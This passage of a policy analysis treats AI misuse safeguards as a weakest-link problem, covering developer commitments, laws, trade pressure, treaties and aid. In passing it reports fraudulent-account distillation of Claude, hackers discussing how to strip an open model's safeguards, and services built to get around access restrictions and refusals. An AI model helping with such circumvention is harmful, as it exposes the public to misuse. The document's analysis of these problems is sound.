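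If a model's risk is measured against a fixed baseline, its developer cannot excuse that risk by pointing to a competitor's more permissive model. One of Anthropic's thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons compares what a team could do with a model to what it could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. California's SB 53 also limits comparisons with other models. It disregards the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, unless the only other sources are general-purpose AI models, such as a permissive chatbot.

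The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets them skip some steps, such as certain outside tests, for a model that is no riskier than a suitable reference model. But a developer can't use a model as a reference if it has reason to think that model's own risks are unacceptable, so a rival's careless release would be a poor basis for lowering safeguards.

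### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic has explained more fully than OpenAI why it won't make every safety commitment alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, drops that unconditional approach. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

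The change is smaller for the best-known kinds of misuse, because Anthropic still plans to maintain its classifiers, access controls and tests to guard against people with basic scientific training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. For novel weapons, there is a wider gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as those for known weapons to more kinds of use, but it recommends that the industry's safeguards make even a well-funded team unlikely to get round them reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model.

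The policy also contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has a clear lead with a highly capable model** | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| **All competitors with such models have strong safeguards** | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
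| **A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promises can only raise its standards, but one careless competitor is enough to release it from the promise to match the careful ones. Its promises to delay also apply only to models that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up, and a model can be very useful to a hacker long before it can do either.

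GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's new risk reports are one protection against this. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says they are meant to disclose when a model poses a serious absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Outsiders can then see that total risk is rising.

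Conditional policies could also discourage rivals from loosening. In the Prisoners' Dilemma above, a developer that loosens first gains $1 million that year, but loses $3 million in every later year if its rival then loosens for good. Staying strict pays as long as each year's profit counts for at least a quarter as much as the previous year's. But carrying out the threat to loosen would harm the public, and the threat would not deter a developer that gains from loose standards whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them some encouragement to stay careful without threatening anyone else.

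### Going first

A company can also act without waiting for others. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy allows such a pause even when none of the three promises requires one. The pause prevents misuse of the unreleased models for as long as nobody else offers anything equally capable. After that, it protects only the people whose attackers don't switch to another company's model.

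Going first may have a more lasting effect if others imitate it. GovAI says that company safety frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and Amodei notes that a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. That sequence shows how a voluntary practice can become an expectation for others, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused the accord.

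Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top." He admits that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, staying in the lead also speeds up the development of more dangerous models.

A developer can also make its model harder to copy. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can see payments and patterns of use across many accounts more quickly than any regulator can. If better detection delays a permissive copy of Claude, it protects people from misuse that Claude's own refusals could not have stopped. This protection also depends partly on what other laboratories do, because their models could still be copied.

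### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can restrict models too. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Both models went offline worldwide. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the department was concerned about cyber risk.

The Chinese company Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day. On social media, its founder lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 18 days offline.

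R Street, an American think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, sees this as evidence that controlling one supplier doesn't control a capability, because users go elsewhere and the United States loses customers and trust. It says GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Within weeks, security researchers found the model similarly good at detecting software flaws, and hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safeguards.

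R Street also points to the limited release of Mythos Preview in April. Two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, soon got comparable results on the same software by running older open-weight models in parallel. The Japanese developer Sakana AI built a system designed to work around access restrictions and reported that the system matched Mythos and Fable.

The timing of GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence than it first appears that the American order caused its release. A company can't build such a model in a day, so Zhipu had almost certainly planned the release before the order, which probably only gave it publicity. Even if the order didn't cause the release, a restriction can still be futile when a substitute was coming anyway.

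A stronger objection is that the models differed in capability. In the simulated network attack described earlier, GLM-5.2 completed fewer than 40% as many steps as the best American models. The one-point difference that R Street reports must therefore come from other kinds of test. The gap may be small for finding software flaws. Even there, it is easier to rediscover a flaw in software where someone else has just found one than to discover it first.

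Casual misusers may also have given up or waited rather than learn to use an unfamiliar model. Nobody has published figures on this, although companies that hosted GLM-5.2 could have checked whether requests for help with cyberattacks rose more than usual during the 18 days.

Withdrawing a model is very different from adding a safeguard. Fable 5 already sent some risky requests to a weaker model, so the withdrawal could prevent only the misuse that got past its safeguards. It also cut off every honest customer. In the notation above, a refusal costs a developer m and part of h, while a withdrawal costs it all its income from the model, which may go to laxer rivals. The episode therefore shows how harmful sudden, broad restrictions can be, but it provides little evidence about whether targeted refusals work.

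Repeated withdrawals might have larger effects than this one. Stout cites research finding that American export controls from 2007 reduced China's imports of the targeted products at first, but also led the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to do more research and file more patents. On the other hand, R Street reports that Beijing seems to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Copies that people have already downloaded would remain, but they would gradually fall behind newer models.

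### Laws that bind only some developers

A permanent law gives companies more time to adapt than an emergency order does. Four laws on advanced AI models show what one state or group of countries can require.

| Law | Main duties relevant to misuse | Main developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
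| **New York RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Large developers of advanced models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Illinois SB 315**, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Large developers of advanced models |
| **EU AI Act**, with duties for these models since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; test models against attack; report serious incidents; protect models from theft | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations |

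*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York rules. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), says Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large developers.

The state laws mostly require companies to be open about their safeguards, rather than to make them a particular strength. A company that promises strong protection has to keep its promise or change it publicly, but another company can comply while promising much less. The laws still allow a clause like OpenAI's, because a company that invokes it is following its published framework. Openness can reduce mistrust between developers, but it has less effect on a developer with little to lose from misuse, unless publicity drives away its customers or staff.

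The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, though developers still have considerable freedom in how they do so.

These laws also focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A pathogen could easily exceed that threshold, but most bombings and data thefts would not. Developers may use the same safeguards against smaller attacks, but SB 53 doesn't require them to plan for those.

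Fines may be too small to change a company's choice. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. In the Prisoners' Dilemma above, a developer that loosens its safeguards alone gains $1 million, so a fine of that size would cancel the gain only if the state were certain to catch it. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter the developer. The real gain for a large company could be much greater. The EU can fine such developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million.

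*Trust or Check?* (2026), which models how users and developers adapt to each other's behaviour, supports this emphasis on incentives. In the model, safe development lasts only when complying is clearly more attractive to developers than risking punishment. It also depends on users being able to keep checking, with help from journalists and other outsiders. Illinois's audits may therefore matter more than a somewhat larger fine, because they increase the chance that someone notices a violation.

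Every threshold leaves some developers out. A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but a small company can still release a model that helps an attacker. Tests based on computing power will also miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to build equally capable ones with less computing power, for example through distillation. None of the laws can restore safeguards that someone has removed from a downloaded copy. The laws still help under the weaker-link rule because they cover most companies with the strongest models, but these gaps would make them almost worthless under a pure weakest-link rule.

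### Whether a large market can export its rules

California and the EU can influence developers elsewhere because few companies want to lose such large markets. A company will usually apply a market's rules worldwide if it earns enough there to justify complying and keeping two versions of its product costs more than using the strict version everywhere.

Suppose the EU requires strict filters, and a developer earns $50 million a year there. The filters would cost it $6 million in the EU and $20 million in the rest of the world, mostly in lost customers. If a separate EU version costs $5 million, the developer will use strict filters only in the EU, at a total cost of $11 million instead of $26 million. If a separate version costs $25 million, it will use the strict filters everywhere.

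A developer can easily vary the filters on a hosted model according to the user's location. Measures that apply to the whole model spread more easily to other countries, because a company that removes dangerous material from the training data, tests the model for dangerous abilities or protects its parameters from theft does so for every market at once.

OpenAI's response to the new laws shows some of this spread. It publishes a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets requirements in both California and the EU. The document sets risk tiers for the four systemic risks named in the EU's Code of Practice: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its own Preparedness Framework in 2025, so European rules appear to have put manipulation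 back into an American company's plans. But a common document doesn't prove that users outside Europe get equally strong filters.

Because misuse can cross borders, Europeans get the full benefit of strict filters only if the developer applies them everywhere. If the filters apply only to users in Europe, a hacker in another country can use the laxer version to attack a European hospital, and a European hacker may be able to get that version by disguising their location. A rule about car brakes, by contrast, protects people on European roads even if the manufacturer sells worse cars abroad.

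Control over market access gives a government less influence over open-weight models because, as Stout points out, a free model has no sales to block. An American export restriction on the developer would not stop people in the United States from downloading a public file, and a ban on the file might conflict with a legal exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the American restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

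A country can still regulate businesses on its territory that host open-weight models. Stout argues that companies providing access are often best placed to prevent misuse. Regulating hosts could work fairly well for a model as large as Kimi K3, but less well for small models that people can run at home. Customers refused by hosts in one country may also find a host abroad.

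## How international agreements and aid can raise the lowest standard

A country can supervise its own AI companies and hosts, but to protect its people from the misuse of models abroad, it also has to persuade, pay or pressure other countries and their developers. Which approach works depends on whether the party responsible for a low standard mistrusts the others, lacks the means to do better, or has too little at stake.

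### Promises that depend on other promises

A party that mistrusts the others can promise to be as careful as they are instead of promising a fixed standard. Many people already behave this way. Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer found in *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games* that players in a weakest-link game match the lowest contribution among the others. But without a binding promise, a group that starts with low contributions tends to continue that way.

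Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, analyse what happens when the promises are binding. Each party commits to a reaction function, a rule that states what it will contribute for every combination of contributions by the others. Contributions run from 0 to H, and party i gets

λ·min(a_1, …, a_n) − a_i

where a_i is its own contribution and λ is greater than 1. This is the weakest-link game from before, with the cost of a unit of effort set at 1. The rule that stands out is to match the lowest contribution among the others. It is the only rule that meets two conditions: it does at least as well as going along with any rule the others all share, and it responds identically to situations that are identical for the party's own payoff.

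Suppose three developers can each choose a safeguard level from 0 to 10. Two promise to match the lowest of the others, and the third promises the same, but only up to 6. If all three start at 10, the third drops to 6, the other two follow, and they stay there. Without the third developer's limit, all three would stay at 10. A developer that promises to match the lowest of the others doesn't risk wasting effort, because it never ends up above that level.

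If all three parties promise only to match one another, they keep their promises whether they all contribute 0 or all contribute 10. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each party judges a set of promises by the outcome it likes best among those that fit them, which here is 10 for everyone. In practice, someone has to make sure that the parties start from the highest contributions. Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change once it is running. It would collect the promises and a deposit from each party, work out contributions that fit all the promises, and spend the deposits accordingly.

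A program can move money, but it can't check whether a company's classifier works, so AI developers would also need an inspector, whose report could cost a company its deposit. As with fines, the deposit would have to be larger if the inspector was less likely to notice a violation.

### Agreements that wait for enough members

Treaties often deal with mistrust through a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until enough parties have joined. In the earlier game where misusers move to whichever model has no safeguard, a company that adds a safeguard alone loses $6 million. If the commitment takes effect only once both companies have signed, a company that signs can gain $2 million and can't lose money by signing.

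Deciding how many parties an agreement should require is harder. In a hypothetical case, ten developers each face safeguard costs of $6 million. Each gains $10 million if all ten adopt the safeguards and $7 million if nine do. If the agreement requires all ten, a developer that refuses to sign gets nothing, while one that signs nets $4 million. If it requires only nine, the developer left out gets $7 million without paying for safeguards, so each would prefer to be left out. Requiring all ten to sign therefore discourages free riding, but it also gives each developer a veto.

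Such vetoes can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. An AI agreement that needed ratification by every country with a capable developer could be delayed just as long, while the number of such countries grew.

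Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested a unanimity requirement in the laboratory. All players had to agree to form an institution, and all had to agree on its decisions. They did form institutions, and contributions rose, but not to the best level, as several standard theories had predicted they would. Removing the risk of contributing alone seems to help a good deal, but it doesn't seem to solve the whole problem.

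### Paying for a poorer party's protection

A party that lacks the means needs help rather than reassurance, and a richer party may gain from providing it. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, model a rich and a poor country that value protection equally. Each is willing to spend a share α of its wealth on protection, but only as long as the other spends as much, so without aid the poor country's spending sets the level of protection for both.

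If the rich country gives money, the poor one spends only the share α of it on protection and consumes the rest. The gift still benefits the donor if the poor country holds less than this share of their combined wealth:

α/(1 + α)

With α at one half, the threshold is one third. The rich country could also help in kind, by building part of the poor country's protection itself. If the two countries have 100 between them, the model gives these levels of protection when the rich country does what is best for itself:

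| Poor country's wealth | No aid possible | Money | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **20** | 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| **10** | 5 | 16.7 | 22.5 |

When the poor country's income is 40, the rich country gives nothing, because the poor one already does enough. When it is 20, the rich country gives 13.3, and it makes no difference whether the gift is money or protection, because a poor country given protection cuts its own spending on it from 10 to 3.3 and consumes the savings. When it is 10, the rich country prefers to provide all of the poor country's protection. This raises the level of protection further than money would, but leaves the poor country with 10 to live on instead of 16.7. In the model, the donor is then better off giving protection, while the recipient would be better off with money.

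No country spends half its wealth on AI safeguards. If α is 1%, the recipient spends 99 cents of each donated dollar on something else, and giving money benefits the donor only if the recipient has less than about 1% of the two countries' combined wealth. This is a strong argument for giving help in kind instead of money when safeguards are a small part of the recipient's budget.

Whether money or help in kind works better also depends on who can provide protection more cheaply. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, found that money can leave both countries better off than help in kind when they are equally efficient. The case for money is stronger if the recipient can provide protection for less. With AI safeguards, the donor can usually provide it for less, because it has already built a classifier and can copy it almost for free. A developer that received money might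 also spend it on making its model more capable.

Lei and colleagues had 140 students in New Zealand play the game in pairs and found that the form of aid mattered even where the model predicted it would not. Money led to more protection than help in kind when the rich player had 6.25 of the pair's 10 tokens, but to less when the rich player had 8.25. Given the choice, rich players preferred to help in kind in both cases, even though it wasn't always in their interest.

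### Paying or pressuring a party with little at stake

A developer that has the means but gains little from protection won't use a free classifier if it would lose customers. Others can pay it to raise its standard. But payments reward carelessness, so a careful developer may pretend to care less to receive them. It therefore makes sense to pay for a result that outsiders can test, and to base the payment on a standard measured before anyone announced the scheme.

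International pressure works by making a country lose something of its own if it keeps a low standard. Other countries can't exclude a careless country from the benefits of less terrorism, but they can exclude its companies from their markets, cloud services and chip supplies. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whole countries, rather than individual companies, as adequate supervisors of AI. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones and would not export chips or other important inputs to them. Each government would do the detailed inspection at home, so the system would rely on governments to do it honestly.

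Trade restrictions also cost the countries that impose them, so each country may leave it to the others to impose them. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, class treaty enforcement as itself a weaker-link good. If one member keeps selling chips to an uncertified country, or lets smugglers do so, the restriction becomes much less effective.

### Which agreements last

Governments can usually leave a treaty, so it has to remain worthwhile for each of them. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, study when this is possible. In their model, members choose the contribution level that is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

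Their 2016 working paper of the same title proves three general results. Identical parties need no agreement if they can already settle on the best equilibrium. If the parties differ and can't pay each other, no agreement that raises the minimum is stable, because the party that wanted the lowest level does better by leaving. If they differ but can pay each other, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the minimum and leaves everyone better off.

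Payments can help, as shown by the earlier example of three parties with preferred levels of 3, 5 and 8. On their own, they end up at 3, with total payoffs of $34.5 million. The best common level for the group is 5.3, with a total of $42.7 million. The party that prefers 3 gets $1.8 million at this level and would get $4.5 million if it left and brought everyone back down to 3. It will stay if the others pay it at least $2.7 million. They can afford this because the party that prefers 8 would lose $4.4 million if it left.

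Now change the preferred levels but keep their average the same, so that the best common level is still 5.3:

| Preferred levels | Level without an agreement | Gain if all three agree | Stable with payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4, 4, 8** | 4 | $2.7 million | Yes |
| **3, 5, 8** | 3 | $8.2 million | Yes |
| **2, 7, 7** | 2 | $16.7 million | No |

In the last case, the careless party needs $5.6 million to stay in the agreement. Each of the other two would pay at most $1.7 million, which leaves them $2.1 million short. Neither would pay more because if it left, the remaining two would still choose a level of 4.5, and it would benefit for free. Agreements are easier to sustain if one party wants much more protection than the others than if one wants much less. But a very careless party is also the reason an agreement would achieve so much. Caparrós and Finus find that when differences between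 parties make an agreement stable, the gains tend to be small, though not always.

A smaller agreement, in which the careless party and just one of the careful ones agree on 4.5, is still stable and achieves 94% of the possible gain. But the careful party outside the agreement pays nothing and does better than the one that joins, so each may wait for the other to pay. A group trying to improve one careless AI developer could get stuck in the same way.

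Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee the best level of security, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in every case. Some of their counterexamples are weakest-link games. The example here needs outside intervention. Governments could contribute the missing $2.1 million, and they would have good reason to if the public benefited. A penalty of just over $2.1 million on the careless party for leaving would also work.

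An agreement that lasts may have changed very little. Arce and Sandler point to the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which required countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. On average, the countries had made two-thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty. An AI agreement would likewise be easy to reach if every leading company could sign it without changing its safeguards. To judge what it achieved, we would need to know which safeguards the companies already had before they signed.

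### Airport inspections

Caparrós and Finus give airport security as an example of a weakest-link good. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited its member states' aviation security since 2002. It keeps the full results confidential, partly because a public list of badly guarded airports would help attackers. Confidentiality also means travellers and investors can't pressure the states that do badly.

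Individual countries can press foreign airports to improve security by setting conditions on incoming flights. In March 2017, the United States banned laptops and other large electronic devices from the cabins of direct flights from ten airports in the Middle East and North Africa. That June, it demanded stricter security at about 280 airports with direct flights to America. By late July, all ten airports had met the new conditions, and the ban had ended.

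So the threat of losing easy access to a large market can change security practices abroad within months, though this doesn't show how many attacks the changes prevented. The threat worked because planes have to land, and the country where they land can turn them away. But a misused AI model can harm a country without anything crossing a border checkpoint. A similar threat to AI companies would have the most force against those that sell to business customers in rich countries.

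### Blacklists against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publicly lists jurisdictions that fall short of its standards. In 2000 and 2001, it named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative. By October 2006, it had removed all of them from the list after they passed new laws and began to enforce them.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes the lists' influence to market pressure. A credible list warns banks and investors about risky countries. They may then restrict those countries' access to capital, which gives the governments a reason to change their policies. If this is right, the body that issues the list doesn't need the power to punish.

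This market explanation is plausible, but Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, call the evidence for it mixed at best. Governments may comply for other reasons, such as diplomatic pressure or embarrassment. A country can also get off a list by passing laws and showing some enforcement while a good deal of laundering continues. Similarly, an AI developer could publish an excellent policy while running a poor filter.

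A similar list for AI might work on companies that depend on foreign investors, cloud providers or chips. China has a large home market and its own banks, so it would be harder to influence than the small financial centres on FATF's early lists. A public ranking of the most permissive models would also help misusers find them, a risk that FATF faces to a lesser degree. Publishing which countries lack inspections would reveal less than publishing which requests each model answers.

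### INTERPOL's databases

*An Evaluation of Interpol's Cooperative-Based Counterterrorism Linkages* (Sandler, Arce and Enders, 2011) estimates that INTERPOL, which connects the police forces of almost every country, returns about $200 for each dollar it spends on counterterrorism. The paper uses records of arrests and of how often countries used INTERPOL's services to estimate the losses INTERPOL prevented. The $200 figure is an average over 12 scenarios with different assumptions about what would have happened without INTERPOL.

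UT Dallas, where Sandler and Arce worked, explained why the return on INTERPOL's counterterrorism spending could be high. INTERPOL spent only $17 million on this work in 2007. If an average attack costs $5 million, preventing four attacks would have covered that spending. INTERPOL helped with far more than four arrests, but the records don't show whether police would have made them anyway.

A return of 200 to one on $17 million would be $3.4 billion. At $5 million per attack, that would mean preventing 680 attacks, more than the 426 transnational attacks recorded worldwide in 2000. The scenarios must therefore be based on a much higher value for the harm prevented. The claim that cheap cooperation can easily pay for itself is much better supported than the estimate of $200 per dollar spent.

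Blomberg (2008), in *Perspective Paper on Transnational Terrorism Policies*, estimated far lower returns for cooperation in a broader sense, at 26 cents per dollar by one method and $1.06 by another. He counted the spending of several other international bodies and the cost of freezing terrorists' funds, and compared attacks by groups such as al-Qaeda before and after 2001. His result doesn't refute the INTERPOL estimate, because he measured a different set of activities, but it shows how much such ratios depend on what economists include.

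Better evidence comes from INTERPOL's border-check databases. Since 2005, countries have been able to connect their border posts to lists of suspects and stolen passports, so an officer can check a document in seconds. Gardeazabal and Sandler (2015), in *INTERPOL's Surveillance Network in Curbing Transnational Terrorism*, estimated that the system reduced transnational attacks by about 30% in countries that used it. For a country the size of France, this means one fewer attack every three years.

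Gardeazabal and Sandler's 2014 working paper had put the reduction at 60%, so the estimate depends on the method. The later paper compares 141 countries and tries to allow for lasting differences between them, since a country may join because it has a terrorism problem. Spain, for example, connected two years after the Madrid train bombings. Gardeazabal and Sandler also think some of the prevented attacks probably moved to countries without the system. If so, the worldwide reduction is smaller than 30%, but nobody has measured by how much.

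Getting countries to use the system was harder than connecting them to it. By 2011, 102 countries had a connection. Gardeazabal and Sandler counted a country as a user only if it made at least 1,000 searches a year. In 128 cases, a connected country fell short of this in a given year, with an average of 79 searches. The problem was worst where someone else had paid for the connection, as in parts of Africa and the Caribbean. Malaysia had been connected since 2007, but in March 2014 two passengers boarded Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 with stolen passports.

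An AI developer with little at stake may install a free classifier and then switch it off, or never look at its alerts. Donors should pay for staff and training as well as software, and check from outside whether the classifier blocks what it should.

AI companies could build a shared list of banned users, similar to INTERPOL's database. A company would check new customers against the list before giving them access to its most capable models. The list would need an appeals process, since one company's mistake could otherwise exclude an innocent scientist everywhere. The list wouldn't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

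### What exists for AI

International work on AI has so far produced more tests, reports and talks than binding limits on misuse. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI institutes, which develops shared methods for testing models. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025, the network changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation rather than safety.

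In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel summarises evidence and doesn't tell governments what to do. Its main strength is that it gives a voice to countries left out of the smaller groups.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a promise of restraint by the two governments and did not cover what their companies should refuse to do for customers. Because both countries are exposed to epidemics, they might find it easier to agree on biological misuse than on cyberattacks, since each may want to keep its own ability to hack.

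China has had binding rules since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI came into force. Many providers have to pass a security assessment and register before they offer a model to the public. Under an accompanying technical document from 2024, the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit would be useful in other countries too, because it stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

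Much of the Chinese test concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model can pass it and still have weak safeguards against hacking. The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover someone abroad who runs a downloaded Chinese model on their own computer. A separate, voluntary framework that Chinese authorities have backed since 2024 does mention the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

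Incident reporting could connect these national efforts. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a common format for reports of harm from AI. California, New York and the EU already require some reports from developers, but a single format would make it easier to notice when the same group has misused models in several countries.

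These efforts differ in whom they can reach and what they can do:

| | Does it reach the least careful capable supplier? | Can outsiders check compliance? | What can it do once weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network of AI institutes** | Members can test its model but can't order changes | Yes for refusals, less so for monitoring and account bans | Measure the danger and warn defenders |
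| **UN panel and dialogue** | Only through the supplier's government | There are no misuse standards to check | Spread evidence and advice |
| **US–China talks** | Yes, if it is in either country and its government acts | Only if both accept tests or inspections | Agree on warnings and on rules for hosts |
| **China's rules** | Yes, for services to the public in mainland China | Foreigners can test the models but not the whole system | Bind hosts in China |
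| **Incident reporting** | Only if someone notices the misuse and reports it | Partly, by comparing reports with police cases | Collect reports from victims and police |

The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 gave defenders a warning before the planned release, but neither institute had any authority over the developer.

Checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests is fairly easy. If a filter misses 5% of them, a tester who tries 60 different ones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The test is reliable only if the company can't recognise the tester and doesn't loosen the filter afterwards. Outsiders find it much harder to check whether a company investigates suspicious accounts or reports them to the police, so an agreement on those duties would need inspectors with access to the company's records.

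### What governments can do about public weights

An agreement on open-weight models has to take effect before release, because nobody can fix the copies already in use. Governments could require tests of every model above a certain level of capability and delay the release of any that would give serious help with a biological weapon. They would have to agree on that level in advance, because a company with a finished model and people waiting to use it has a strong incentive to argue that the model falls just below the threshold.

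A more modest agreement would require only advance notice. If a developer warned defenders two months before releasing a model unusually good at hacking, an organisation that needs three months on average to fix its systems would have about a 49% chance of finishing before the release, under the same assumptions as the earlier head-start calculations. The notice would have to describe the model's abilities in enough detail for defenders to know what to fix, without giving attackers the same information.

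After a model is released, governments can still agree on common duties for companies that host large models, so that a customer refused by one host can't switch to another abroad. They can also ask the main download sites to remove versions with the safeguards stripped out. These steps would slow people with little skill or money. Others will keep private copies, and countries have to rely on defences such as software updates and DNA screening to protect against those people.

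### Objections from small companies and poorer countries

Common minimum standards can protect large companies from competition. A safeguard that costs $6 million a year takes 0.06% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 30% at one with $20 million. Large companies also have more staff to send to the meetings where officials write the rules, and may recommend what they already do.

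Exempting small companies would remove the burden but leave the same gap as the revenue thresholds in existing laws. It would be better to exempt models too weak to do serious harm, whoever makes them. Small developers of stronger models could then receive a free classifier and subsidised tests. Rules can also specify a result, such as resistance to a set of attacks, and let each company find the cheapest way to achieve it. Larger companies would still have some advantage under these measures.

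Poorer countries complain instead that rules written mostly by richer countries would burden them. Few of them have companies that build the most capable models, yet they could lose access to cheap open-weight models and have to pay for inspectors they hardly need. A blacklist could also scare investors away from a country that was already doing its best to comply.

An agreement can avoid much of this by placing its main duties on the few countries where companies build or host highly capable models. Other countries could join later, would get money and time to prepare, and would face penalties only if they refused help. They should also have a say in the standards, partly because they have as much to lose from an epidemic as the first members and often have weaker hospitals.

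The loss of access is harder to make up for, and it can create customers for businesses like the platform in the chikungunya case. An international scheme that checked researchers' identities and laboratories, then gave them supervised access to good models, would help poorer countries do medical research. It would also take honest customers away from platforms that specialise in getting around refusals.
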